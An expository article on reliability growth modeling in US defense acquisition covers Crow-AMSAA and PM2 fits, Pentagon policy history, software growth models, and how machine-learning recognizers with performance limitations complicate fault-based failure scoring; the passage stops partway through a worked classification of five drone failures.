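# Reliability Growth Models and Machine Learning in Defense Testing

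## What reliability growth means and why defense programs use it

Reliability growth is the improvement in a system's reliability that comes from finding and correcting the ways it fails. In US defense acquisition, the term also refers to a method of managing that improvement. A program tests prototypes, traces each failure to a cause, changes the design and tests again, while analysts plot the results against a statistical curve that should end at the required reliability. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a Pentagon-commissioned study, dates the modeling to 1964, when an engineer named Duane published a pattern in the failure records of aircraft accessories. The method was refined on mechanical and electronic hardware. Military systems now also include machine-learning components, which can fail even when nothing in them is broken.

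### The basic quantities

A system's reliability is the probability that it performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. A reliability figure is meaningless without that period and those conditions. The same small surveillance drone might be 95% reliable over half an hour in calm air but very unreliable over six hours in blowing sand.

A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its failure definition requires, so someone has to write that definition first. For the drone, the definition might include any loss of video longer than ten seconds. A fault is a defect in a part, design or program that can cause failures and that engineers can, in principle, find and remove. For example, a cracked solder joint is a fault that can cause a failure such as a blank screen. A failure mode is a distinct way of failing, with its own cause and rate. If the video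 sometimes drops out because a joint cracks and sometimes because the radio overheats, the drone has two failure modes, even though the operator sees the same blank screen in both cases.

Analysts calculate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by exposure, the amount of use over which they counted those failures. For the drone, flight hours are the natural measure of exposure. Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment. When the intensity is constant, its reciprocal is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time from one failure to the next.

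With a constant intensity, the probability of flying t hours without a failure is

R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF)

A drone with an MTBF of 100 hours therefore has a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of completing a 10-hour mission without a failure. The same drone has only a 37% chance of completing 100 hours without a failure, which surprises people who mistake the MTBF for a lifespan. Doubling the MTBF to 200 hours raises the probability of completing the 10-hour mission to about 95%.

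The formula implies that a drone that has flown 500 hours has the same chance of surviving the next ten hours as a new one. Bearings and batteries don't behave that way, so the assumption of a constant failure rate needs a justification.

### Where a constant failure rate comes from

For hardware, the justification is the number of parts. Suppose the drone has 200 parts that matter, each lasting 20,000 hours on average, and maintainers replace each one when it fails. At first all the parts are new and few wear out. After enough replacements, their ages are mixed. Some parts are nearly new and others are near the end of their lives, so about the same number fail in any given stretch of flying. The drone then fails about 200/20,000 times per hour, or once every 100 hours, with no visible pattern, even though each part wears out on a fairly predictable schedule.

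Probability theorists call the general result the Palm–Khintchine theorem. It applies when parts fail independently and no single part dominates the total. Real fleets satisfy this only roughly, and a fleet that is brand new or whose batteries all came from the same bad batch departs from it. Still, the approximation is good enough that engineers treat the failure rate of mature hardware much as they treat its weight, as a property of the hardware itself.

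In the standard defense model of reliability growth, as the National Research Council explains, the failure intensity falls while testing and fixing go on. When growth testing ends, the system is supposed to have a constant MTBF from then on, equal to the reciprocal of the last failure intensity.

Software has never fit this picture well, because code has no population of aging parts and responds identically each time the system calls on it for the same operation. The randomness comes from how often users call on each operation, so a software failure rate describes both the program and the way people use it. For this reason, the National Research Council calls the derivations of the common growth models "predominantly hardware-centric", though it allows that the resulting curves may still fit test data that mix hardware and software failures. Defense programs do mix them in practice, because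 the usual scoring rules count every system failure, whatever its origin.

### One turn of the test-analyze-fix cycle

Reliability growth comes from test-analyze-fix, a process that is easiest to follow on a single physical part. Suppose the drone flies 400 test hours and fails 8 times, giving a failure intensity of 0.02 per hour and an MTBF of 50 hours. Four of the eight failures are video dropouts.

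Technicians open the camera mount after the first dropout and find a hairline crack in a solder joint. To find out why it cracked, they put a good unit on a vibration table and reproduce the crack at the frequency the rotors reach in a steep climb. The root cause is an unsupported length of cable that flexes the joint, so the engineers add a clamp. The drone then flies again under the same conditions to see whether the dropouts have stopped and to check that the clamp has not introduced a new failure mode, such as chafing the cable.

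Fixes are rarely perfect. If the clamp reduces the rate of dropouts by 75%, it falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 per hour. Engineers call that 75% the fix effectiveness factor. The clamp doesn't affect the other four failures, so the drone's total intensity becomes 0.0125 per hour and its MTBF rises from 50 to 80 hours. The chance of completing a 10-hour mission rises from about 82% to about 88%.

This arithmetic depends on the fix being local. The clamp acts on one joint and does not change the rates of the other failure modes, so an analyst can subtract its effect from the total.

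The first few rounds of the cycle usually bring the largest gains. A failure mode that occurs on average once every 50 hours has a 98% chance of appearing in a 200-hour test, while one that occurs once every 2,000 hours has about a 10% chance. Testing finds the frequent modes first, and removing them helps most. Eliminating the first mode in this example reduces failure intensity 40 times as much as eliminating the second. As the frequent modes are removed, each further improvement takes more test hours to find and yields less. The Crow-AMSAA model, the military's standard growth model, represents this slowing as a power law in cumulative test time. Reliability in any particular program will grow less smoothly than the formula, because failure modes appear at random times and reliability improves in steps as fixes are made.

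All of this also assumes that test conditions stay the same. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test first in the cold, where they find and fix several failure modes, and then in the heat. Measured reliability may drop in the second test even though the design now has fewer failure modes. One could argue for a separate growth curve for each environment. The Council considers this somewhat extreme, but it insists that growth is specific to the conditions of use. Fries, Cherry and colleagues (2015), in *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"*, warn that defense testing does not always keep conditions the same.

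### Why the Pentagon requires growth curves

The case for requiring the method came from test results. Between 2006 and 2011, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges systems independently of the programs that build them, sent Congress evaluations of 52 systems. According to the National Research Council, half had missed their reliability threshold, the minimum they had to demonstrate, and the office judged 30% unsuitable for field use. The Pentagon cancelled none of them, and Fries and colleagues add that all 52 went on to full-rate production.

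By another count, 30% of 170 systems since 1985 had not demonstrated their required reliability. In a separate count for fiscal 2011, 9 of 15 systems missed their reliability thresholds. For the most expensive class of programs, the department estimated that the share of operational tests meeting reliability requirements fell from 41% in 1985–1990 to 20% in 1996–2000.

Such misses are expensive. In a 2010 memo that the National Research Council quotes, the test office described a drone for the Army's infantry brigades that averaged 1.5 hours between system aborts, less than a tenth of the requirement. Supporting one brigade's operations would have required 129 spares. The same memo put the cost of making the F-22 fighter acceptably reliable at $700 million.

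Growth methods were not new by then. The Department of Defense's handbook on them, *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), revises a 1981 original, and its cover marks it as guidance only. But during the 1990s the department loosened its oversight of contractors, lost much of its reliability engineering staff and, in 1998, cancelled its main reliability program standard. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found that the department had stopped using reliability growth in development more than 15 years earlier.

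The return came in stages, which the National Research Council sets out:

- In 2007 an Army acquisition memo told programs to set an early reliability threshold, by default 70% of the final requirement, and to reach it by the end of the first full-system developmental test.
- From 2008 the Pentagon's test office demanded specific plans for reliability growth in each program's Test and Evaluation Master Plan, the document that lays out all of a system's testing.
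- In 2009 Congress required growth programs in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act.
- In 2011 a department-wide memo made growth curves themselves mandatory, first in the systems engineering plan and then, from Milestone B, in the test plan as well. Milestone B is the decision that admits a program to full engineering development.

*Implementing new RAM initiatives in Army Test And Evaluation* describes the Army evaluators' own plan for carrying out the new policy. The plan includes growth programs with planning curves built on a model from AMSAA, the Army's systems analysis agency. The "AMSAA" in "Crow-AMSAA" refers to this agency.

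It is less clear whether the rules made systems more reliable. Several years in, the National Research Council saw no significant improvement in the share of systems meeting their reliability thresholds. It suggested that recent results might still reflect the practices of the 1990s, because systems take 10 to 15 years to develop, or that programs might be writing growth plans without following them. A survey analyzed by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, was more encouraging. Programs with a comprehensive growth effort were more likely to meet their reliability goals in testing, and those that set and met reliability criteria for entering operational tests did far better than the rest. These are correlations, and a program that has to show good reliability before a test will tend to show it during the test too, so the results are consistent with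 the view that growth management helps but don't prove it.

The requirement to plan with curves still stood in mid-2026. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a program's lead systems engineer must develop a planning curve for each reliability threshold and include it in the systems engineering plan and, from Milestone B, in the test plan. The program then reports its progress every quarter until it reaches the threshold. The official who approves the engineering plan can waive parts of it, including the curve. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, runs to April 2026 and lists no replacement for this instruction. The *Reliability and Maintainability Engineering* page of the Department of War (the department's new name) still cites it as the governing direction.

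The newer rules for test plans are less strict about the form a growth strategy takes. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) calls for measures that cover the program's "reliability growth strategy" but does not specify a curve. This also applies to systems that use artificial intelligence, for which it refers testers to a companion manual on the aspects specific to AI.

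### A component that learns from data

The drone might also carry a recognizer, a program that marks the vehicles in each camera image. To build it, developers collect many thousands of aerial images in which people have drawn boxes around the vehicles. An algorithm then adjusts the millions of numbers inside the program, called weights, until its boxes roughly match the human ones. This process is called training, and it makes the recognizer a learned component, a part of the system whose behavior comes from data instead of hand-written rules. The developers then freeze the weights and load them onto the drone.

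The recognizer works well on scenes that resemble its training images. Suppose those images all came from dry country in summer. In December the drone flies over snow, where the trucks are under white netting and the low sun casts long shadows, and the recognizer misses half the trucks. These misses are failures by any sensible definition, but a technician who opens the drone will find no equivalent of the cracked joint. The processor works, the code runs as written, and the weights are the ones that passed every earlier test. The recognizer has a performance limitation, which means it cannot handle some inputs correctly even when it works as built.

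The developers can respond by retraining. They gather winter images, have people label them, add them to the training data and run the algorithm again to get new weights. On a program schedule, this looks like the "fix" step of test-analyze-fix. Unlike adding a clamp, however, retraining can shift every weight in the recognizer at once. It may therefore change how the drone handles desert scenes that caused no trouble before, and an analyst can no longer assume that the other failure rates stayed the same.

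The assumption of a constant failure rate also loses its basis, because the recognizer's errors don't come from a stock of aging parts. With the same weights, it may miss one truck in fifty over desert and one in two over snow, so its failure rate depends on both the recognizer and the scenery. Ordinary software's failure rate also depends on its inputs, but a recognizer's camera images vary far more than the menu choices and messages most programs receive.

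The drone program must still draw its reliability growth curve. *DoDI 5000.88* even calls for separate curves for critical subsystems when one curve cannot adequately describe the whole system, and a recognizer that the mission depends on is an obvious candidate. An analyst will have to plan the curve, score the missed trucks, choose what to count them against, decide how much credit to give a retraining, and show that the drone meets its requirement. These steps rest on different assumptions, so a component that fails without a fault may invalidate some but not others.

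## Planning and fitting a growth curve on a conventional program

### Duane's straight line

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, was monitoring hydromechanical devices, generators, jet engines and other aircraft equipment that designers were still improving. For each item, he divided the cumulative failures by the cumulative test hours and plotted this failure rate against the hours on logarithmic axes. The points fell along a roughly straight, descending line (Hall, 2008, *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems*).

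A straight line on such a plot means that every doubling of test time cuts the cumulative failure rate by the same percentage. The steepness of the line is the growth rate, α. If α is 0.5, a program has to quadruple its test hours to halve its cumulative failure rate. Duane thought 0.5 would hold for any program, which turned out to be optimistic. In the Department of Defense handbook, historical growth rates for systems that accumulate hours or miles average 0.34 and range from 0.23 to 0.53.

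Duane had found a pattern in data, but he had no theory of failure to explain it and made no allowance for chance. If a prototype fails three times in its first hundred hours and once in its second hundred, its design may have improved or it may just have been lucky, and the plot alone can't show which.

### Crow's statistical version

Larry Crow supplied the missing statistics in the 1970s, and the Army's AMSAA popularized them. In the Crow-AMSAA model, failures arrive at random, and the number in one stretch of testing is independent of the number in any other. The expected number of failures by cumulative test time T is

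N(T) = λT^β

and the failure intensity at that moment is the slope of this curve:

λβT^(β−1)

The parameter λ sets the scale and depends on the unit of exposure, such as hours or miles, while β sets the shape. The model keeps Duane's line, with β equal to 1 − α, but also gives a probability for every possible count of failures, so an analyst can calculate how far chance might have shifted the result. Statisticians call the model a nonhomogeneous Poisson process because its intensity changes over time.

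If β is below 1, the intensity is falling and reliability is growing. At β = 0.5, for example, the second thousand hours of testing should produce 41% as many failures as the first thousand. If β is exactly 1, the intensity is constant, as it would be for a system that nobody is changing. If β is above 1, failures are coming faster. At β = 1.5, the second thousand hours should produce 83% more failures than the first. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a software vendor's guide, calls this deterioration. But a move to harsher test conditions would have the same effect on β, so a value above 1 doesn't show that the design got worse.

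### A fit to eight failures

Suppose a drone flies a 1,000-hour test while engineers fix problems as they find them. It fails at 5, 20, 50, 110, 200, 330, 500 and 740 hours. (If two identical prototypes shared the flying, the analyst would add their hours together at each failure.) The gaps between failures are getting longer, and the analyst wants to know by how much.

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the values of β and λ that make the observed failure times most probable. For a test that stops at a preset time T, with F failures at times X₁ to X_F, the estimates are

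β = F / [ln(T/X₁) + ln(T/X₂) + … + ln(T/X_F)]

λ = F / T^β

| Failure | Test hours (X) | ln(1,000/X) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.298 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.912 |
| 3 | 50 | 2.996 |
| 4 | 110 | 2.207 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.609 |
| 6 | 330 | 1.109 |
| 7 | 500 | 0.693 |
| 8 | 740 | 0.301 |
| Total | | 18.126 |

So β is 8/18.126, or about 0.44, and λ is about 0.38. Early failures contribute the largest logarithms, so a test whose failures bunch at the start has a low β. If the failures had been spread evenly over the test, the logarithms would have averaged about 1 and β would have been near 1.

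The failure intensity at the end of the test simplifies to βF/T, which here is 0.44 × 8/1,000, or about 0.0035 failures per hour. This gives a current MTBF of about 283 hours. Dividing 1,000 hours by 8 failures gives only 125 hours. That cumulative average poorly describes the drone at hour 1,000 because it gives full weight to failures from the first weeks, whose causes the engineers have since tried to fix. The chance of completing a 10-hour mission is 92% with an MTBF of 125 hours and about 96.5% with an MTBF of 283 hours.

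The analyst can also extend the curve. Under the model, MTBF rises in proportion to T^(1−β), so a requirement of 500 hours means solving

283 × (T/1,000)^0.56 = 500

which gives T of about 2,770 hours. The program would need another 1,770 hours of flying, during which the model predicts only four or five more failures for the engineers to learn from. The growth rate of 0.56 that this forecast relies on is also already above the top of the historical range.

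With only eight failures, these estimates are very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.22 to 0.73, so if the model is right, the drone is almost certainly improving, but the pace could be anywhere from modest to very fast. An approximate formula of Crow's, which the Department of Defense handbook uses for subsystems, gives a 90% lower confidence bound on the current MTBF of about 142 hours, half the estimate. The forecast of when the MTBF will reach 500 hours is even less certain. If the drone had failed once more, at hour 990, β would have been 0.50, the current MTBF would have been 224 hours, and the forecast would have been about hour 4,930.

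The MTBF estimate becomes more precise as more failures are observed, but slowly. In an example in the same handbook, two prototypes fail 45 times in 300 hours, and the estimated MTBF is 8.07 hours. The 90% interval runs from 5.7 to 11.9 hours, so its upper limit is about twice its lower limit.

Analysts usually check whether the power law fits the data. The standard check, the Cramér–von Mises test, compares the share of failures that had occurred by each failure time with the share the model predicts. A large score is evidence against the model. The drone data score about 0.02, well below the cutoff of 0.210 that ReliaSoft gives for eight failures at the 5% significance level. This is only weak evidence for the power law, since many other curves would also fit eight points.

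### Planning with the same curve

A program has to draw its planning curve before it has any failures to fit. The power law is awkward for this because at time zero the intensity is infinite and the MTBF is zero, and no real prototype starts there. AMSAA's planning version gets around the problem by holding the MTBF at a flat average, M₁, until the first test phase ends at time t₁. After that

MTBF(t) = M₁ (t/t₁)^α / (1 − α)

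Suppose the planners expect the drone to average 50 hours between failures over a first phase of 200 hours, and want to raise that average to 200 hours by the end of testing. With the historical average growth rate of 0.34, they need about 3,480 hours of testing. If they shorten the first phase to 100 hours and change nothing else, the formula gives only 1,740 hours, even though the drone is no better and its engineers work no faster.

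The National Research Council lists this sensitivity to the first phase as a drawback of the method, and the Department of Defense warns planners against picking a t₁ too short for engineers to make significant fixes in it. The curve also has no upper limit, so with enough test hours it will reach any MTBF, including ones the design could never support.

### Modeling the failure modes themselves

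The other main approach starts from the failure modes. Each mode makes the system fail at its own constant rate, independently of the rest, until a fix lowers that rate. Analysts divide the modes into A-modes, which the program will not correct, and B-modes, which it will correct if testing reveals them. Failure modes in an off-the-shelf commercial radio would typically be A-modes, because the program can't redesign the radio. Managers make this division, and they sometimes change it when a mode turns out to matter more than they thought.

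Each fix then gets a fix effectiveness factor. In the historical data that the Department of Defense reports, system averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.70. A factor of 0.70 leaves 30% of the mode's failures in place. Engineers often assign the factors by judgment. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended*, a reference page for users of commercial growth software, recommends testing a fix before assigning it a factor, and suggests 0.4 or less for analysts who want to be conservative.

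These ingredients set a ceiling, which the literature calls the growth potential. It is the MTBF that the system would have if testing exposed every B-mode and engineers fixed each one with the stated effectiveness. Suppose a drone's A-modes contribute 0.002 failures per hour and its B-modes 0.008. The total is 0.010, an MTBF of 100 hours. With an average factor of 0.7, the lowest intensity the program can reach is

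0.002 + (1 − 0.7) × 0.008 = 0.0044

or an MTBF of about 227 hours. No amount of further testing will raise it above that. If the requirement is 300 hours, the program has to change something else. Moving half of the A-mode rate into the B column, perhaps by replacing the radio, would raise the ceiling to 270 hours. Better engineering that lifted the average factor to 0.85 would raise it to about 312. Even perfect fixes would stop at 500 hours, because of the A-modes.

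PM2, the main planning model of this kind, estimates how quickly testing approaches the ceiling. Let λ_A and λ_B be the initial intensities of the A-modes and B-modes, d the average fix effectiveness factor, and h(t) the intensity of the B-modes that testing has not yet exposed after t hours. If engineers have fixed everything found so far, the expected intensity is

λ_A + (1 − d)(λ_B − h(t)) + h(t)

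These terms are the failure intensity from modes that engineers will not fix, what remains from modes they have fixed, and the intensity from modes they have not found. PM2 sets h(t) to λ_B/(1 + bt), where b reflects how quickly testing exposes modes. For the drone above, reaching an MTBF of 170 hours requires exposing 74% of the B-mode intensity. Reaching 200 hours requires exposing 89%, which takes three times as much testing. For this reason, the Department of Defense recommends setting the goal at 60% to 80% of the growth potential, or about 136 to 182 hours for this drone.

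The National Research Council reproduces a PM2 curve for a complete plan from the same handbook. The system starts with an MTBF of 25 hours. Testing pauses for three corrective action periods, which raise the MTBF to 42, 73 and finally 90 hours, the goal for the end of developmental testing. The planners assume that a failure must occur at least four months before one of these periods for its fix to be ready in time. Operational testing is closer to real use and tends to expose new failure modes, so the planners take off 10% and expect an MTBF of 81 hours there. The requirement is only 65 hours. The planners aim higher because the program has to demonstrate the requirement with 80% confidence in one limited test, and a system whose true MTBF was exactly 65 hours would probably fail.

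The example is also ambitious by the handbook's own standards. It assumes that the program will address 95% of the initial failure intensity with an average fix effectiveness of 0.80, which puts the growth potential at about 104 hours. The 90-hour goal is 86% of that, above the recommended maximum of 80%. If the fixes were only as effective as the historical average of 0.70, the growth potential would drop to about 75 hours and neither 90 nor 81 would be attainable, but the planned curve would not show this before test results came in.

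Unlike the power law, PM2 depends on quantities that managers can influence directly, such as how many failure modes they fix and how well the fixes work. A 2011 Army memo quoted by the National Research Council made PM2 the default planning model for the Army's largest programs, though evaluators could specify another method where a system's characteristics warranted it.

### Crediting fixes before anyone has tested them

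Programs often save their fixes for the end of a test phase. The failure data then come from the old design, but decision-makers want to know how reliable the new one is, and it hasn't been tested yet. Estimating the new design's reliability is called projection.

ReliaWiki gives an example with 42 failures in 400 hours, for a demonstrated MTBF of 400/42, or 9.5 hours. Ten failures came from A-modes and 32 from 16 B-modes. Engineers planned to fix all the B-modes after the test. A simple way to credit the fixes is to discount each B-mode failure by the effectiveness of its fix, so that a mode with two failures and an effectiveness factor of 0.67 counts as 0.66 of a failure. This reduces the 42 failures to about 17.8 and raises the MTBF to 22.4 hours.

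Reliability analysts used this adjustment widely before Crow replaced it, and it is too generous. The 32 failures are an estimate of the rate of all the B-modes, including those that happened not to appear in this test. Discounting all 32 therefore gives the program credit for fixing modes that it has never seen, and the result is really the growth potential. Crow's projection adds back a term for the unseen modes, which it estimates from how often new modes were still turning up when the test ended:

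- The A-modes contribute 0.0250 failures per hour.
- What remains of the B-modes after discounting contributes 0.0196.
- The correction for unseen modes contributes 0.0215.

The total is 0.0661, so the projected MTBF is 15.1 hours. The fixes still help a lot, but less than half as much as the simple discount suggested.

The size of the correction makes sense given the source of the data. The Department of Defense, which uses the same example, explains that the data came from a computer simulation of a system with 100 B-modes, 16 of which had been found after 400 hours and 42 failures. The National Research Council also mentions simulation studies showing that two discounting schemes used for missiles were strongly biased upward, especially when true reliability was improving only modestly.

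Crow's extended model covers the common case in which engineers make some fixes during the test and delay the others. The analyst fits the power law to all the failures to get the current failure intensity, then replaces the part due to the delayed modes with the intensity projected for those modes after the fixes. The handbook's example adds 14 failures from modes that engineers fixed during the test to the 42 above. The demonstrated MTBF is 7.7 hours, and the extended formula projects about 11 hours after the delayed fixes.

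The combination is not entirely consistent, because under the power law, a growing system's failure intensity eventually falls toward zero, while the A-modes and the delayed modes are supposed to keep causing failures at a constant rate throughout the test. The Department of Defense acknowledges this but says it matters little as long as those modes make up a small enough part of the total.

### What the models assume

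The details vary from model to model, but a conventional growth analysis relies on these assumptions:

- Test conditions stay constant, unlike in the earlier example of a cold test followed by a hot one, and resemble the planned use.
- Design fixes are the only thing that changes. If a program adds new functions halfway through, or if the people scoring the test start counting failures differently, the curve mixes those changes with the effect of the fixes.
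- Failures are independent. One failure mode doesn't trigger another, and a bad week doesn't make the next week worse.
- Fixes are effective. The failure-mode models need each fix to remove roughly the fraction of the failure rate that the engineers claim for it.
- Fixes introduce no new failure modes.

To address the first of these, Crow proposed dividing a test into balanced intervals, each containing the same mix of stresses as the planned mission. In the Department of Defense's example of a tank, every interval would match the mission's cannon rounds per hour and its proportions of main roads, secondary roads and open country. Failure counts from different intervals are then comparable, even if conditions vary a lot within each interval. This works when planners can name the stresses that matter and there are few enough to balance.

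New failure modes are harder to deal with because the models don't account for them. ReliaWiki notes that if a fix creates a new mode, the fix is less effective than the analyst assumed. Treating a new mode as a loss of effectiveness is often a tolerable approximation for mechanical hardware, because engineers know which parts a fix such as a clamp touches and can watch those parts in the retest.

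### The 2015 verdict

Statisticians and engineers were arguing about these models well before machine learning was applied to them. One complaint was that under the power law, reliability improves continuously, even while nobody is changing the design. Real growth comes in steps, when fixes go in, and by 1993 researchers had built a model in which reliability could rise only at those points. Hall's literature review describes 25 models just for tracking growth. The National Research Council concluded that no model was best for all circumstances and that the Pentagon should not impose one arbitrarily.

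The Council's 2015 assessment differed across the three ways the Pentagon uses the models. It considered them reasonable for planning, provided the inputs are plausible. Planners know so little about a system before testing starts that no method is clearly better, and a curve at least forces them to budget test hours and set interim targets. A good way to choose β, for instance, would be to look at how the reliability of similar systems had actually grown, but the panel could not determine whether programs commonly did this.

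The Council accepted the models for tracking, which covers estimates like the drone's current MTBF of 283 hours, if analysts first check the assumptions. It suspected that many analysts don't, and that the models are often used only to draw a curve through points. It doubted that models used this way would do better than ordinary regression.

The Council declined to support using the models to predict when a system will reach a required reliability, or what its reliability will be at some later date, unless they are comprehensively validated for that purpose. It expected that such validation would regularly show the models failing to predict reliability "past the very near future". This was the panel's judgment, not a trial result, but the arithmetic above is consistent with it. The claim that the drone will reach 500 hours at hour 2,770 is a forecast of this kind, and one extra failure moves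 it by more than 2,000 hours.

The assessment reflected concerns that time on test often predicts reliability poorly, because systems improve through fixes rather than hours of testing, and that the models generally omit test conditions. A program can therefore match its planning curve closely and still field an unreliable system if its tests were easier than real operations. The Council nonetheless called the requirement to present and update a growth curve "eminently reasonable" and suggested that a large departure from the curve should prompt an in-depth review of the program.

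### How software came in

The randomness in software failures comes from the inputs. Suppose the drone's navigation code contains a fault that crashes it every time the satellite signal drops out during a turn through due north, and only then. If that combination occurs about once in 300 flight hours, at unpredictable moments, the crashes look just like those of a hardware failure mode with an MTBF of 300 hours, and an analyst can put them on the same growth curve as hardware failures.

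The 300-hour figure depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input or condition occurs in actual use. Over a city with poor satellite reception, the combination might occur every 30 hours, and the same code would have ten times the failure rate. The assumption of constant test conditions therefore matters at least as much for software as for hardware. Software is easier in one respect, because programmers can often remove a fault completely once they understand it. The Department of Defense notes that software fixes may have higher effectiveness factors than the historical average.

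Software engineers also developed growth models of their own. One of the best known is the model that Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published in 1979. It assumes that a program starts with some number of faults, a on average, that each has the same chance b per hour of causing a failure, and that programmers remove each fault as soon as it shows itself, without adding others. The expected number of failures by time t is

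a(1 − e^(−bt))

and the failure intensity is abe^(−bt). If a program starts with 50 faults and b is 0.002 per hour, then 1,000 hours of testing should find about 43 of them. The remaining 7 would produce a failure about every 74 hours. After 2,000 hours, on average less than one fault would be left, and the MTBF would be about 546 hours.

This curve levels off at a because the program eventually runs out of faults, whereas the expected failures in the Crow-AMSAA model rise without limit. The curve's predictions for the end of testing are probably too optimistic, because real faults differ enormously in how often users trigger them, and the last few tend to be rare ones that take far longer to find than the formula predicts. The later Musa-Okumoto model accounts for this by having cumulative failures grow with the logarithm of test time. PM2 uses the same logarithmic form for the number of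 B-modes that testing should reveal, so the hardware and software fields arrived at similar mathematics.

In both traditions, the analyst has to know what caused each failure. Fitting the Goel-Okumoto model requires telling a new fault from a repeat of one that programmers thought they had removed, and using PM2 requires assigning every failure to a mode. An engineer can find the cause of a cracked joint or a crash on turning north, name it and recognize it the next time.

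## Deciding whether a failure has a fault behind it

A growth analysis starts from a list of failures and their causes. On a defense program, that list comes from a scoring board of representatives of the users, the developer and the testers, who read the incident reports from a test and classify each incident. The US Army Developmental Test Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 1-1-030 RAM-D and ILS Analysis* (2008) lists what testers record for each incident: the failing component and its serial number, the operating time, the effect, the reason if they know it, and the corrective action. The board then assigns a severity and a "chargeability", meaning the element it considers the primary cause.

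Chargeability largely decides whether a failure counts against the requirement. In developmental testing, problems with the contractor's hardware or software normally count, while crew errors, maintenance errors, bad manuals, supply problems and poor training are normally reported for information only. The severity classes in the Army's example assume that a failure requires a repair. Every "operational mission failure" is also an "essential maintenance action", because the item needs work before it is ready for another mission. In one sample entry, a vehicle has a mission failure at 2,930 miles and technicians replace the brake shoes.

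A drone's failure to recognize a truck doesn't fit this form. No component with a serial number has failed, and maintainers have nothing to do, since the drone is as ready for its next mission as it was for the last one. ("Training" on the Army's list means training soldiers.) The list is not exhaustive, so a program could add a category for performance limitations. A board without that category would probably charge the miss to software, because the contractor delivered the weights as software. That is reasonable for counting failures, but it implies that there is a software fault to remove, and analysts tend to give software fixes high effectiveness factors.

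### From fault to error to failure

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from computer science. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a causal chain in which a fault produces an error, an incorrect part of the system's internal state. If the error reaches the service the system delivers, the result is a failure.

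The navigation crash from the earlier software example follows this chain. The fault is a wrong instruction that stays dormant until the satellite signal drops out during a turn through due north. That combination activates the fault, the program computes an impossible heading (the error), and the navigation system crashes (the failure). If the program had overwritten the heading before anything used it, there would have been an error but no failure.

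The chain continues from one component to the next. When the recognizer misses a truck, it has failed, and the software that draws the operator's map receives a faulty input. An analyst studying the whole drone can treat the recognizer as a single part with a miss rate, but one who wants to improve the recognizer has to look for a cause inside it.

Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Under this broad definition, people can judge or guess that something is a fault even if they can't locate or remove it. Test-analyze-fix needs a narrower definition, in which a fault is something engineers can find and remove. Much of the disagreement over learned components comes from switching between the two definitions.

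The definition of failure also covers a system that complies with its written specification but doesn't do what it is for. In that case the fault is in the specification, and people may recognize it only after seeing the consequences. Avižienis and colleagues accept that this makes some failures "subjective and disputable".

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

The car industry had to make a sharper distinction, because driver-assistance systems can cause accidents when nothing in them has broken. The ISO 26262 standards cover hazards from malfunctions, meaning random hardware failures and systematic faults in hardware or software. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), a separate standard, covers hazards from what it calls functional insufficiencies.

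A functional insufficiency can be an insufficiency of specification, where the designers asked for the wrong behavior or left something out, or a performance insufficiency, where the component can't do the job well enough in some circumstances. The latter is a performance limitation in the sense used for the drone. The standard's examples include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varied sensor inputs or conditions. ISO notes that these are particularly relevant to machine learning.

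An insufficiency causes harm only when something in the surroundings exposes it. ISO calls this a triggering condition. For a camera that can't cope with glare, a low sun straight ahead would be one. The northward turn played roughly the same role for the navigation code, but that code contains a wrong instruction that an engineer can find without considering the turn. The camera meets its design, so an engineer who leaves out the sun has no such error to find.

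The standard also separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal as reducing the risk from both. Unknown scenarios resemble failure modes that a growth test has not yet exposed. However, a growth model assumes that each mode already exists in the design and has a fixed rate, whereas the rate of failures from an unknown scenario also depends on how often that scenario occurs in the world.

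### Five failures for the board

Suppose the drone fails five times in a test, and each failure looks the same to the operator, with no marker where there was a truck.

| What happened | Can engineers locate a cause? | Is there a local repair? | Can a test show that it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cracked lens blurred part of the image | Yes, a visible crack | Yes, a new lens and a stronger mount | Yes, by repeating the landing that cracked it |
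| A coordinate bug put the marker 200 meters away | Yes, a wrong sign in the code | Yes, one corrected line | Yes, by replaying the recorded flight |
| Labelers had left flatbed trucks unmarked in the training images | Yes, in the data | In the data, but not in the weights | Partly, with new images of flatbeds and of everything else |
| The requirement never mentioned snow, and the truck stood in snow | Yes, in the requirement | On paper, or by forbidding flights over snow | Partly, for the kinds of snow that testers can reach |
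| The truck was under unfamiliar camouflage, and everything worked | No | None known | Only for that camouflage |

The cracked lens is the easiest to repair but not necessarily the easiest to recognize. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025), which covers both physical malfunctions and algorithmic errors, points out that faults early in a perception system propagate through the later stages. A crack therefore looks like poor recognition at the output. Technicians can find out whether the lens is the cause by fitting a good one and flying the same pass again. Replacing the lens only restores the drone to its earlier condition, so the engineers also have to strengthen the mount for reliability to grow.

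The coordinate bug was in ordinary code. The recognizer marked the truck correctly, but the code then converted the position wrongly because the camera was pointing backward. Avižienis and colleagues call this a "solid" fault, meaning that engineers can reproduce its activation at will. Once they have corrected the sign, they can replay the flight and watch the marker land on the truck, so an effectiveness factor close to 1 is easy to defend.

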